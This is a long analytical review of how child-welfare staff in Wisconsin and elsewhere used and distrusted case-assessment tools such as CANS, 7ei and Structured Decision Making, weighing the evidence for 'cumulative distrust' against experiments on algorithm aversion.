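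In 35 of the 40 consultations that Saxena observed, the team turned to LPS only toward the end, as a requirement to get through. The timing alone proves little, since it makes sense to discuss a case before rating it. The interviews are better evidence, because 16 of the 20 interviewees were indifferent to how the agency administered the tool, and one supervisor let the consultants score it however they liked. The teams also had little power over what they were recording. They might identify a crowded court calendar or a reluctant district attorney as the obstacle, but they couldn't change either, and the court could disregard their recommendation. They had already planned whatever they could do themselves before they reached the form.

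Eight interviewees did see some use in it. A consultant called it "kind of an extra push", a reminder that if parents were not completing their services, the team had to look at other options. It also made new caseworkers more aware of the deadline. The added urgency may spare some children years of uncertainty, but it may also separate a child from a mother who needed a few more months.

### Seven subjects for a team to discuss

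The agency developed Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) because its program directors worried that only some teams were practicing trauma-informed care. The program director said that the agency had also once given every family the same treatment, sending them all to parenting classes, therapy and other support services, and that this had failed.

At a 7ei meeting, the team discusses seven domains, scores each one and agrees on what to do next. The table summarizes each domain, with invented details for the seven-year-old boy from the earlier example.

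| Domain | What the team considers | The boy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What the child has been through | Hunger and nights alone |
| Impact | How it has affected the child's functioning | He sleeps badly and fights at school |
| Perspective Shift | Whether caregivers connect the behavior with the trauma | His foster mother takes the fighting for defiance |
| Regulation | What sets off distress, and what to do about it | Raised voices frighten him |
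| Relationships | Progress in building strong relationships | He likes his football coach |
| Reason to Be | Identity, purpose and ties to family, community and culture | He has lost touch with his cousins |
| Caregiver Capacity | Whether caregivers know how much they matter and have support | His mother has no one to help her at night |

A team need not give every domain equal time. Early in a case, the teams concentrated on Prevalence and Impact and then on Perspective Shift. When a child had been in care for a long time or had moved several times, they spent more of the meeting on Regulation and Reason to Be. The resulting plans were often modest. A consultant said a family sometimes needed a picnic, or a sport they had never tried together, more than another referral to therapy.

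Another consultant described a boy whom the agency had placed with well-off foster parents in a five-bedroom house, with a good school and a big backyard. He was not used to any of it and shut down completely. The team found an aunt in Chicago with a two-bedroom home and five other children, and he thrived there. Saxena and colleagues use the case to contrast CANS, which matches a child's needs with a foster home's resources, with 7ei, which takes account of identity and family. The case illustrates the difference well, though a sensible caseworker might well have thought of the aunt without any tool.

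Supervisors follow the 7ei scores over time, and if a child's Regulation score keeps falling, the team consults a clinical supervisor and draws up new steps. The scores predict nothing and trigger no payment or transfer. The system links them to case notes, so a program director who sees a change can look up what was happening. The agency's leaders resisted combining the seven domains into one index because they thought people are more likely to manipulate an assessment when it produces a single number that matters, and their experience with CANS gave them good reason to think so. But they also used 7ei to judge whether the agency's own approach was working, which gives supervisors some interest in seeing the scores rise. Neither paper reports a check on the scores' accuracy, and outsiders cannot examine how a team arrives at a score because the leaders did not allow the researchers to publish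 the full tool.

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees liked the way 7ei let a team brainstorm. The case manager who did not want to refer the teenage girl to HART said she was glad not to have to decide alone, and that the tool guided her thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do". Thirteen were frustrated that the law did not recognize 7ei and that they still had to complete CANS. They evidently would have accepted a legal mandate for a tool they thought was right.

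All this took a large investment. The tool was one part of a four-part program that also included continuing training, new trauma assessments, and supervision by specialists, including Bruce Perry, who developed the trauma model the program is based on. A foundation granted $450,000 toward setting up and studying the program, according to the agency's summary of an evaluation (2024). To save effort and keep discussion free, the agency trained only one person on each team, a supervisor or permanency consultant, to score the domains. Even so, 11 interviewees said that 7ei had added tasks to an already heavy workload. The program director also told Saxena and Guha that home visits take skills that new graduates lack, and a meeting cannot supply information that a caseworker did not know how to get.

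In some cases the courts made the work pointless. A mother might complete everything the team had planned and make her home safe, but the district attorney's office would still oppose the children's return because of her criminal record, past drug use or violence in the home. A supervisor complained that the lawyers did not visit parents' homes every month or talk to parents daily. The complaint is understandable, but weighing past violence is part of a district attorney's job, and a team that has helped a mother for a year may be too hopeful about her. Through 7ei, staff came to understand such families better and had reason to expect that their understanding would count, so unfavorable decisions were harder to accept.

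### The study that staff cited

Staff were convinced that research had proved the value of 7ei. In meetings they cited "the study" to argue that the lawyers and judges should trust their judgment more, but only the program director could find it when the researchers asked. Saxena and colleagues themselves cite *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019) as proof. That evaluation covered 598 children and included interviews with ten staff. Children in the program were more likely to reach permanency, but the program was not associated with improved safety.

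The agency's summary gives more figures. From 2013 to 2016, two teams used the full program, while two comparison teams used only general trauma-informed strategies. In the program group, 30 percent of children returned to their parents, 14 percent went to guardians and 14 percent were adopted. In the comparison group, the figures were 20, 6 and 4 percent. The totals were 58 and 30 percent, a very large difference for a social program. Children in the program also moved between placements less often. The summary mentions that the program was meant to improve safety but omits that it failed to do so.

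The result is tentative because the study was quasi-experimental, with children not randomly assigned to the program, and because the 598 children belonged to only four teams. One outstanding supervisor on a program team, or a comparison team with unusually difficult cases, could account for much of the gap. Adoption takes a long time, so the program teams may also have started with more children who were already close to being adopted. Statistical adjustment can deal with some differences between the children, but it can do little about differences between four teams.

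The authors' independence is also less clear than staff believed. Saxena and colleagues call all five independent researchers, but the agency's summary uses that word only for Topitzes, a university evaluator. The other four are listed in the publication under a different shared affiliation, probably the agency. Evaluations often have authors from the agency being evaluated and may still be sound, but an outside group ought to repeat this one before anybody calls the program proven.

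Even if the program did work, the study cannot show how much of the effect came from 7ei scoring, because the program teams also had more training, better assessments and expert advice. Any of these might have helped without the scoring. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The review *Trauma Informed Child Welfare Systems* describes a project in Massachusetts that compared 55,145 children in areas with a trauma-informed program with 36,108 in areas without one. The children in the program areas had fewer substantiated reports of maltreatment, but more reports overall and more placements away from home. The staff in Wisconsin had some evidence to cite against a judge, but much less than they thought.

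### The four tools compared

The researchers sorted the interviewees' remarks about each tool under nine headings, such as expertise, training and resources, and counted how many people saw a good or bad effect under each. The table below gives the lowest and highest of these counts. It leaves out the heading for laws and policies, where a "positive" effect mostly meant that people knew the tool was compulsory.

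| Tool | Required by | What it decides | Is the output binding? | Good effects (of 20) | Bad effects (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | State | Foster parents' supplement; also recommends services and level of care | Yes for pay; officially no for level of care | 8 | 14–18 |
| AST | State | Whether HART takes over a case | Yes | 13–14 | 12–15 |
| LPS | State | Nothing directly; records legal progress and obstacles | No | 8 | 12–16 |
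| 7ei | The agency | Nothing directly; guides the team's plan | No, though falling scores lead to a consultation | 12–18 | 11 |

The counts are rough, since the 2021 paper reports that AST came up in 13 interviews but attributes complaints about it to 15 people. For LPS, it reports 13 interviews and 16 people. The order of the tools is more reliable than the exact figures because it matches what staff said at length.

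7ei differed from the other tools in many ways at once. The agency had designed it around a theory its staff already believed in, and supported it with training and supervision. The team made the decisions and had several scores to consider, rather than a single result they had to follow. The tool also identified things staff could do themselves, and staff believed it worked regardless of what the study showed.

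Like 7ei, LPS left the decision to people, and teams completed it together and used it to follow a case over time, yet hardly anyone cared for it. Those features therefore cannot be enough to win trust. AST shows that staff may learn from a tool and still object to what it makes them do. Because there are only four tools and 7ei differs from the rest in at least six ways, several explanations fit. For example, the only tool the agency had designed was also the only one with a large training program, so nobody can separate the effect of local design from the effect of the training.

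Loyalty may also have played a part. The agency says it has trained more than 75,000 people in the 7ei framework, so the tool was part of its public reputation, and staff may have been readier to criticize the state's forms than their employer's own. To find out which factors mattered, researchers would have to study 7ei at an agency that did not develop it. If the state ordered such an agency to complete 7ei at every meeting, with no extra training or supervision, its staff might well leave it until the last five minutes, as the Wisconsin teams did with LPS.

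## How distrust built up, and whether the study shows that it did

Staff at the Wisconsin agency thought very differently of its four tools, yet the researchers drew a general conclusion about trust. Saxena and colleagues described an "accumulation of distrust" toward algorithms in 2021, and in 2023 Saxena and Guha called it "cumulative distrust", meaning distrust that grows with each disappointing experience of a tool. Each paper has only a few sentences on the idea, so readers must infer most of the reasoning from the surrounding examples.

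### The researchers' account

Saxena and colleagues' account of how distrust built up starts with a worker who knows something about a child that a tool leaves out. Their two examples are the consultant who could see a child's yearly crisis coming and the supervisor whose team understood why an abused 12-year-old boy behaved as he did. They noted some version of the complaint that tools leave out what workers know in 14 interviews, 10 of the 15 planning meetings and 30 of the 40 permanency consultations.

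This matters because workers could not ignore the result. CANS still determined the foster parents' payment, and the team still had to refer the boy to HART, the anti-trafficking unit. Foster parents who found a payment too low argued with the case manager, and a case manager who referred a child lost the case. Saxena and Guha add that caseworkers must answer for bad outcomes even when a tool has made the decision for them. This is plausible, but neither paper describes anyone at this agency who was blamed for a tool's result. There is much stronger evidence that the tools created extra work and conflict for staff.

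The same thing then happens again. A case manager with 20 cases and one foster child in each would complete at least 40 CANS assessments a year, at two per child. According to the researchers, each bad experience makes the worker a little less willing to believe the next result.

Confusion about who ran the tools added to the distrust. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees could not say which role or office CANS belonged to. Each office that handled it used it for its own purpose. Fifteen said that CANS, AST and LPS meant different things in different contexts. A worker who thought a result was wrong had no obvious person to take it to. Saxena and Guha argue that spreading tools across an agency also moves responsibility from one group to another. For example, the teams that sent children to HART did not have to find the time to investigate their cases.

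Saxena and colleagues explain these problems with a framework they call ADMAPS, short for Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector. Its three elements are the worker's discretion, the agency's procedures and resources, and the algorithm itself. The central idea is that improving one often damages another. CANS gave the state a uniform procedure for setting pay, but its formula calculated pay directly from the ratings, which left caseworkers with little official say over the amount. They regained some influence through the ratings, which were all they still controlled.

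This describes what went wrong with CANS well, but it is less useful for studying how trust changes. The researchers sorted staff's remarks under nine headings, three for each element, and neither trust nor time is among them. A worker who had disliked CANS since the first day and one who had slowly lost faith in it over ten years would both count as reporting a bad effect on, say, professional expertise.

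### How workers responded

Caseworkers gamed CANS, and teams filled in LPS at the end of meetings because they had to. New staff, according to the program director, did neither. The director said the agency could hire only recent graduates, who were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". Fourteen interviewees worried that tools were becoming a safe default for caseworkers, because questioning a result made more work for them. This is a weak form of trust, since a tired new worker may accept a score without believing it. The account of junior staff also comes from their seniors, as only one interviewee had less than three years' experience.

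Saxena and Guha prefer to call the gaming "repair work", a term they take from the technology scholar Steven Jackson. They distinguish it from "data labor", the work of collecting and entering information, because the state plans for data labor but not for repair work. A caseworker does data labor when she rates a child's sleep and anxiety, and repair work when she later changes those ratings because the payment would not keep the placement going or because the form recommends a kind of home that has no vacancy. Saxena and Guha think caseworkers do this to make the tool work for families as well as for the government.

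Repair work can also keep a bad tool in use. As long as caseworkers quietly correct the results, payments go out, placements last and state officials have little reason to suspect a problem. The repairs may add to the distrust, because a caseworker who has changed ratings to get a payment knows how unreliable those ratings are. Saxena and Guha similarly report that caseworkers could see every item that went into CANS, which allowed them to manipulate it, and that this further reduced their trust.

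The program director did not regard any of this as a reaction to a bad tool, and said that calling it gaming "would mean we are gaming all policy". Saxena and Guha make the same point by distinguishing rules from standards. The state issued CANS as a rule, which fixes what must happen when certain conditions hold, but the staff treated it as a standard, which leaves a professional to judge how it applies.

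If the director is right, gaming is weak evidence of distrust, because caseworkers would bend even a policy they believed in when it didn't suit a particular family. But comparing gaming to ordinary professional judgment is too generous. A social worker who applies a standard can normally explain the decision to a supervisor or a court, whereas a caseworker who changes a score from 1 to 2 falsifies the record and gives no reasons.

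### Whether distrust grew

The researchers did not measure trust over time. They interviewed each person once, and neither paper compares meetings from the start of the fieldwork with meetings from the end, although two years of observation might have allowed it. No one quoted about CANS says they used to trust it. The closest is a supervisor's comment that it had "become all about the rate". A supervisor did describe a "whole change of mindset" over AST, but she meant a greater awareness of trafficking, which she appreciated.

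Comparing staff by experience gives a rough check. If distrust builds up with use, newer staff should have less of it, and the director's remark about recent graduates fits that pattern. However, one of the strongest complaints came from a permanency consultant with only three years in the field. "Oh and I hate the CANS!" she said, adding that she had said many times that it should not be tied to money. She is only one person, but her dislike may not have come from completing the form repeatedly, because caseworkers complete CANS, and Saxena and Guha do not mention it in their description of a permanency consultant's job.

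She may have picked up her opinion from colleagues. Most case managers leave within two years, which allows time for only four or five assessments of any one child. Newcomers who learn from experienced staff how to raise a score presumably also learn why staff think it necessary. So distrust at the agency could have been steadily high for years, with each new worker acquiring it in a few months. An observer at team meetings would hear the same complaints whether workers had learned distrust from colleagues or developed it by using the tools themselves.

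Turnover also affected who could be interviewed. Saxena and Guha cite earlier work suggesting that risk assessments add to caseworkers' frustration and so lead them to quit. If the most frustrated people had already left, the interviews would understate distrust. But the researchers deliberately sought out experienced staff, who had more time to build up grievances, so the interviews could instead overstate it.

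Saxena and Guha write of distrust in "algorithmic decision-making", but 17 of the 20 interviewees did not at first recognize CANS or 7ei as algorithms, even though the training material for CANS calls it one. The consultant who hated CANS worked it out during the interview, when she realized that staff put in scores and the system generated a rate. She clearly disliked CANS before then. People can distrust a form without calling it an algorithm, but it is hard to see how staff could have formed a view of algorithmic decision-making in general when they didn't think of their own tools as examples of it.

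Saxena and colleagues also claim that workers distrust algorithms that are poorly explained to them. Their interviews show that staff understood the tools poorly, but the researchers do not report whether the three people who recognized the tools as algorithms trusted them any more. A better explanation of CANS might have increased distrust, since staff most disliked its link to money, which they already understood well.

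### One tool, every tool, or orders from outside

"Cumulative distrust" could mean that workers came to distrust one tool more and more, and CANS is the most likely candidate. In the interviews, 12 people said a child's first assessment was the most useful. This describes a decline over the child's case, not over the worker's career. A case manager who trusts the first assessment and doubts the second has good reason to do the same with the next child, because the foster parents again have no payment to protect at the start. It is plausible that distrust of CANS grew over time, but the study does not show it.

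It could also mean that distrust of one tool spread to the others. In that case, staff should have distrusted 7ei too, since they used it in the same meetings, but most of them liked it, and most also credited AST with teaching caseworkers something. Staff also distinguished between parts of the same system. The consultant who hated CANS said of a risk score, "It tells me nothing," but found it useful to know from the records that a family had received drug treatment or housing help.

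It is harder to rule out that distrust spread among only the three state tools. Still, staff disliked CANS for its effect on pay, AST for taking children away from their case managers, and LPS for its vague ratings, and such different complaints probably had separate causes. The best evidence that experience with one tool affected another is that the agency's leaders refused to give 7ei a single overall score after seeing what happened to CANS.

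Saxena and Guha later stretch the term to include caseworkers in other places who found that predictions of a family's long-term risk did not help with immediate problems, such as unstable housing. That is a reasonable complaint about predictive risk models, but it comes from different workers using a different kind of tool, so it cannot show that anyone's distrust built up over time.

A third possibility is that many staff had a standing objection to compulsory tools that did not depend on being disappointed by them. Fifteen interviewees doubted the quality of the data that such tools rely on, because families often hide things from caseworkers, whom they see as agents of the state. One supervisor could not understand why anyone would consider putting such inconsistent information "in some data system to bust out a decision". He would presumably have raised the same objection to a tool he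 had never used.

The staff objected when people who did not know the family required them to follow a result they thought was wrong. They said much the same about district attorneys and judges, whose decisions involved no algorithm. They did not object to all requirements, since many of them wanted legal recognition for 7ei.

Of the three explanations, the one that best fits the interviews is that caseworkers already held this more specific kind of objection, and each tool then gave them new, particular reasons for it. The study is convincing about those reasons and how often they came up. To find out whether distrust also grew, a researcher would have to ask caseworkers the same questions when they start the job and every few months afterwards, and record how the tools affected their cases in between.

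### Experiments on algorithm aversion

Psychologists have measured this kind of loss of trust in the laboratory. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five studies in which people used real data to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their reward would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

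The usual explanation for distrust is that people expect a machine to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) reviews this research and describes a sharp drop in trust after a single visible error. If caseworkers reacted this way, they would lose faith in a tool after the first few bad cases rather than after years of disappointment.

More recent experiments narrow the finding. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), report four experiments, one of them a direct replication of an influential earlier study. People avoided an algorithm mainly after it made "blatant" mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently spot. Equally large mistakes that were harder to notice had less effect. Two of the experiments also tested reactions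 to human mistakes, and people avoided a human who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had.

Convention also affects how people judge an algorithm's errors. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025), Tariq and Koehler ran two studies, with 1,199 participants in all, in which people read about errors by humans and by algorithms. Participants who had read that humans conventionally made such decisions judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than human errors. The difference was much smaller among those who had read that algorithms conventionally made them. In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) found no sign of aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions that came from a human or an algorithm.

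Some of these findings fit the Wisconsin case. The supervisor who had known the 12-year-old boy for years saw sending him to HART as a blatant mistake, and staff's complaints about lawyers are in line with the finding that people also avoid humans who make mistakes. But if Tariq and Koehler's result applied there, staff should have been fairly forgiving of CANS, because it was the conventional way to set foster parents' pay.

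The laboratory experiments are also only loosely comparable to casework. Their participants can usually see the right answer afterwards and are free to drop the model, whereas caseworkers were never told a child's correct CANS score and had to use CANS. Workers who must use a tool can show distrust only by complaining, changing what goes into it or ceasing to care, and people do all of these for other reasons too.

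Even in an experiment, confidence in one's own judgment can be mistaken for distrust of an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that people in both groups failed to follow an algorithm's correct advice about 45 percent of the time. The researchers note that some of these people may simply have been confident in their own first answer. The same could be true of a case manager who ignores a rating because she knows the child.

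Other experiments suggest that people accept a model more readily if they are allowed to adjust its output, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested this again in a preregistered version of an earlier study. Caseworkers had in effect found a way to adjust the output of CANS, but this did not make them like the tool. They had to do it in secret, by entering ratings they did not believe, which is very different from openly correcting a result.

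*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small pilot study in medicine, comes nearest to the measurement that Wisconsin lacks. Participants, mostly nurses, worked through 21 invented cases and said after each recommendation how far they trusted it. Trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another, although both contained errors. The researchers warn against assuming that trust declines steadily whenever people encounter mistakes. How it changes seems to depend on which cases people see, in what order, and how convincing the recommendations look.

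All of this research deserves some caution. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that, of the hundreds of experimental papers he read, fewer than one in ten made their data openly available. Very few were preregistered, with a plan of analysis published in advance. Collins' sample was informal, but the conflicting results on aversion give little reason to disagree.

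### Error or sound judgment

The word "aversion" implies that the distrust is a mistake. That fit the 2015 experiments, because the model forecast better than the people whom participants preferred. In Wisconsin, nobody knows whether the tools did better than the staff. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (2026), a study set in physical education, makes the general point that lower trust after a disagreement may be a sensible correction or resistance to being contradicted. Researchers cannot tell which it is without a known right answer.

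Whether the distrust was justified probably differs from tool to tool. Staff were right to distrust later CANS scores as a measure of a child's health, since they knew that colleagues had changed some of them. They were also right to think that a "Good" rating on LPS could mean little more than a date in court. It is unclear whether they were right to distrust AST, because nobody followed up the children who were sent to HART on the basis of it.

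Caseworkers can be right about a tool's weaknesses and still make unreliable judgments themselves. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared caseworkers' written notes with their scores on an older risk assessment and concluded that neither gave a full picture of a family. Two of these researchers also co-wrote the Wisconsin research, so they knew that caseworkers' judgment has limits too.

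A generally suspicious attitude also doesn't seem to help people catch a tool's errors. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes four experiments in which some participants were told to stay skeptical and check every piece of advice from an AI system that made mistakes. They did better than the others in only one experiment, and about the same or slightly worse in the rest. Workers benefit from distrusting a tool only if they know where it is likely to fail.

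Saxena and Guha have a good name for this, "informed mistrust", but they apply it to 7ei and not to CANS. By using 7ei together, teams learned to expect little from it when a court or a policy would settle the matter anyway. The term would also suit the therapist who was happy to use CANS to talk about a child but refused to treat a worse score as bad news, and the supervisor who went through AST with her caseworkers and discussed each red flag. These people had worked out which parts of the tools to use rather than giving up on them.

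Saxena and Guha warn that staff could stop using even 7ei if too many cases end with a court ignoring what the team has learned. This is a prediction of cumulative distrust, and 7ei would be a better place to test it than CANS because staff trusted 7ei to begin with. A researcher could return to the agency after several more years of lost court cases and ask whether staff still trust it.

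## Field studies of assessment tools in Australia, England, Denmark and other US agencies

Staff at the Wisconsin agency had reasons for distrust that might not exist elsewhere, above all the link between CANS and foster parents' pay. Researchers have also studied child-protection workers who had other tools that were not tied to such payments. Much of this research concerns the hand-rated Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools. Some of these workers completed a tool only after making the decision it was meant to guide.

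### "Just another form to fill in"

Queensland, in Australia, introduced SDM in 2005 with eight tools. *Statement of Victoria Van Houdt*, evidence that the child-safety department's acting chief practitioner gave to a state inquiry, lists them. Two are for handling a new report, one is for assessing a child's immediate safety, and one is for assessing the risk of future harm. Two more cover the strengths and needs of parents and children, and two are for reviewing the risk later in the case.

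Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys studied how the department's staff used four SDM tools in their daily intake and investigation work. They report in their ethnography, *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), that staff did not use the tools as the designers intended and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

Gillingham (2014) looks more closely at the Family Risk Evaluation, the tool for assessing future risk. Practitioners did not use it to help them decide, and saw it as "just another form to fill in". They evidently completed it because the department required it. Gillingham concludes that the tool therefore failed to direct services to the children who most needed them.

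The finding about expertise is separate and possibly more serious. A beginner who relies on a form to judge a family may not learn to do so without it, whereas a worker who ignores the form has to learn. The Wisconsin program director feared this kind of reliance among recent graduates. A worker is unlikely to both ignore a form and depend on it, so workers in Queensland probably differed in how they treated the tools.

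Queensland has since dropped most of these tools. According to Van Houdt, a 2021 review recommended replacing the three risk tools with written guidance, and in April 2025 the department retired the two intake tools as well. Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making*, the department's policy since that month, covers only the safety assessment and the two strengths and needs assessments. Of the four tools in the ethnography, probably only the safety assessment is still in use.

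Van Houdt says that the review also had to make sure the tools were culturally appropriate, so this was not simply an admission that workers had ignored the forms. The review ran alongside *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, for which Brian Jenkins and Clare Tilbury analyzed the records of 17,851 children investigated in 2018. The Queensland Government (2026) has responded to the inquiry's final report, so the remaining tools may change again. *Risk assessment approaches in child protection*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, also lists New South Wales and South Australia as users of SDM.

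### Deciding first and scoring afterwards

Bosk (2015), in *All Unhappy Families*, found that some workers overruled SDM and others depended on it in one US state, which she calls State A, where the legislature required SDM in all casework. She recorded more than 70 hours of interviews with 35 child-protection workers from three offices. She asked them to go through several of their own cases, including a recent one, a difficult one and an easy one, and then the SDM forms for the same cases. Discussing actual cases is a better way to learn what workers do than asking what they think of the tools, although the workers were all volunteers and may have tidied up their accounts.

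Eleven of the 35 saw themselves as making their own decisions. They decided on an outcome first and filled in the forms at the end. Because the score had consequences for the family, they chose answers that would produce the risk level they had in mind.

One of them, Rob, said he could do the forms in his sleep. He remembered relying on the risk score only once in a long time. He had been unsure which of two categories a case belonged in, and his supervisor suggested he complete the form as carefully as he could and see the result. He thought nobody read the forms once they were filed, and that they let the state show it had done something. Colleagues who took over his cases relied on his written report and what he told them in the handover meeting.

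Another investigator, Jennifer, admitted that she left even the safety assessment until she was ready to close the investigation. Workers should complete it near the start, because they use it to judge whether the child is safe now. By the time Jennifer completed it, she had already made that judgment herself and acted on it.

This looks much like the gaming of CANS in Wisconsin, except that workers in State A changed their answers because they trusted their own judgment more than the form, not because they were bargaining over a payment. Bosk also cites an earlier study in Illinois, in which workers inflated risk scores to get services for their clients.

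These 11 workers objected mainly that the form looked objective but depended on who completed it. Rob guessed that if 50 workers received the same borderline complaint, about 20 would put it in one category, 20 in another and a few in others. He may well be right, since Bosk cites research in which child welfare workers agreed on how a case should proceed only 25 percent of the time. But such disagreement is as much an argument for a common form as against one. The form does not reduce it partly because some workers fit their answers to a decision they have already made. A form completed this way also cannot correct a worker's mistake, because the score only reflects the opinion the worker already held.

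Other workers told Bosk that they relied on SDM to decide what to do. These workers were more often women, African American or relatively inexperienced, while white men and people with more than eight years' experience were more likely to adjust the forms. Bosk argues that a worker's social standing affects how free they feel to overrule a tool. If so, how much the form determined what happened to a family would depend on which worker handled the case. Bosk adds that all the workers kept some discretion in practice, including those who said they made no decisions.

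The idea is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. The sample included six white men and seven people who had been in their current jobs for more than five years, and the published figures for race and sex cover only 31 of the 35 participants. The people who had used the forms longest trusted them least, which would be expected if distrust builds up with use. However, the same pattern would appear if workers had become more confident in themselves, and Bosk did not track anyone's trust over time.

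Like Wisconsin's workers, State A's workers had several tools: the safety and risk assessments, one for returning children to their parents, and two for needs and strengths. One of the last two is also abbreviated CANS, but it is a different tool from Wisconsin's. The workers mostly criticized the risk assessment, which had the most influence on what happened to a family.

### A score that workers could only raise

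State A's risk form has one list of items for neglect and another for abuse. The worker adds up the points on each list, and the higher total sets the risk level. A parent with three points for abuse and six for neglect scores six. If the worker has also found that maltreatment took place, the agency's next step depends largely on the risk level.

| Risk level | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
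| Low or moderate | III | The family needs community services, which it can accept voluntarily; refusal may move the case to Category II |
| High | II | Child-protection services become compulsory, and the parent goes on the state's abuse and neglect registry |
| Intensive (sometimes high) | I | The agency petitions a court to remove the children, and the parent goes on the registry |

Employers can search the registry. People on it cannot go on their own child's school field trips or hold jobs that bring them into contact with children, so a single point can lead to a parent losing a job.

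Some of the points come from facts that parents cannot change. The form scores the number and ages of the children in the home, and adds two points if either parent suffered abuse or neglect as a child. It also counts earlier complaints, even if investigators found nothing. Workers told Bosk that hostile neighbors and ex-partners in custody disputes made false reports, and each false report counted against the family the next time someone called. One worker, Angela, described first-time cases in which having four children and the children's mental health problems were enough to put a parent on what she called "the unfit list".

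Workers who thought a score was too low could raise it with a supervisor's approval, but nobody could lower one. In some cases, such as a serious non-accidental injury to a child under two, workers had to raise the level to intensive. Bosk traces these rules to the fear of leaving a child in a home where the child later dies. Such deaths become public scandals, while families suffer needless removals out of public view.

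In the conference paper *What Counts?*, which draws on the same number of interviews, Bosk (2016) concludes that the rules may lead to more needless removals. She proposes that workers also be able to lower a score, with a committee of experts reviewing such requests. Her conclusion about removals is reasonable given the rules, but she did not count removals or check what later happened to high-scoring families. (Bosk used the same main title for a 2018 journal article.)

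Workers could get around a high score only by finding that no maltreatment had occurred. An investigator called Lauren visited a family after a report that the children had no food or clothing, and found plenty of both. The family's history still produced a very high score, but the score had no effect because Lauren denied the complaint. If she had found a real but minor problem, she would have had to overlook it or put the parents on the registry, so the rule gives conscientious workers a reason to record less than they know.

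Defenders of statistical tools can answer part of the criticism by pointing out that the form includes earlier complaints because, in past cases, they were associated with later reports of maltreatment, and that a complaint can predict later reports without being anyone's fault. Bosk accepts that these risk factors are well validated, and cites over 100 studies from various fields in which statistical methods did better than professional judgment. But she argues that poor and minority neighborhoods attract more scrutiny from child protection. If so, a form that counts complaints partly measures how closely people were watching a family.

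The workers' objection is strongest against the agency's use of the score. State A used the risk level to decide how many visits a family received each month. An old complaint may be a good reason to visit a family more often, but it is a much weaker reason to put a parent on a registry that employers can search.

*The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares two states' policies for the same SDM risk assessment. It attributes differences in the tool's use to policy and to the tool itself rather than to individual workers. The tool leaves a conflict between statistical and professional judgment unresolved. This makes Bosk's earlier finding about race, sex and experience somewhat less important as an explanation.

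### When the form found too little

The 11 workers in State A often wanted to protect a parent from a score they thought too high, but workers can also do the opposite when they think a score is too low. For *It’s the Only System We’ve Got*, Copeland (2021) interviewed 18 investigators in four urban counties for 45 to 90 minutes each. The paper is mainly about the surveillance of families, and it discusses SDM partly because of what investigators did when they did not believe it.

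One investigator, Julia, said the tools' results sometimes indicated that a child could go home when staff felt something was wrong that the tools had not fully covered. In those cases, she increased monitoring of the family until she could confirm or rule out the suspicion. Another investigator, Corey, had no evidence of abuse on paper but thought he could see intimidation in a child's eyes, so he asked the judge to replace the mother's overnight visits with monitored ones. He also complained that some scores were too high because of a family's history, which he called "very unfair".

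Corey therefore doubted both reassuring and alarming scores and trusted his own reading of the family instead. Because he distrusted the tools, the mother got less time alone with her child. In other unclear cases, investigators asked parents to take drug tests or made more unannounced visits. They told Copeland that they were afraid of missing something, especially after a child known to the department had died, and that they could lose their jobs or even go to prison. A worker with these fears will probably find it easier to disregard a reassuring score than an alarming one.

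Copeland rejects the common suggestion that a worker's judgment can serve as a check on a flawed algorithm, arguing that both bring in subjective assumptions that reform cannot remove. The interviews give reason to doubt that workers' corrections are always an improvement, but they do not show that Julia and Corey were wrong. Corey may have noticed real abuse that no form would have caught. Copeland quotes only a few of the 18 investigators on the tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what distrust can lead to than of how common it is.

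### Forms without a score, and an algorithm without users

In ethnographies published in 2010, Karen Broadhurst, Sue White, David Wastell and colleagues described how social workers in English children's services carried out initial assessments, which they had to finish within seven working days. The social workers recorded their work in the Integrated Children's System, a national design for electronic forms and case records. The researchers saw them take shortcuts to meet the deadline and find ways around forms that did not suit the case. The trouble came from the timetable and the amount of recording, not from distrust of a risk score, since the forms did not calculate one.

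An official report, *Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work* (Kirkman and Melrose, 2014), also found that time and workload pressures made social workers rely more on intuition. A long form with a short deadline could therefore increase the reliance on intuition it was meant to reduce, because completing it leaves less time for other work.

The English government stopped requiring councils to use the Integrated Children's System in 2010. In 2013 it dropped the separate deadline for initial assessments and set a limit of 45 working days for a single, fuller assessment.

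The Danish study *A tool, connector, or data processor* (2026), published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, covers an earlier stage, before caseworkers had anything to use. The researchers followed scientists and IT developers who were building an algorithm for child welfare administration. They argue that the developers were in effect creating three algorithms: a docile tool for the caseworker in casework, a means of connecting data in public data systems, and a data processor in the legal assessment. These versions partly coexisted and partly conflicted.

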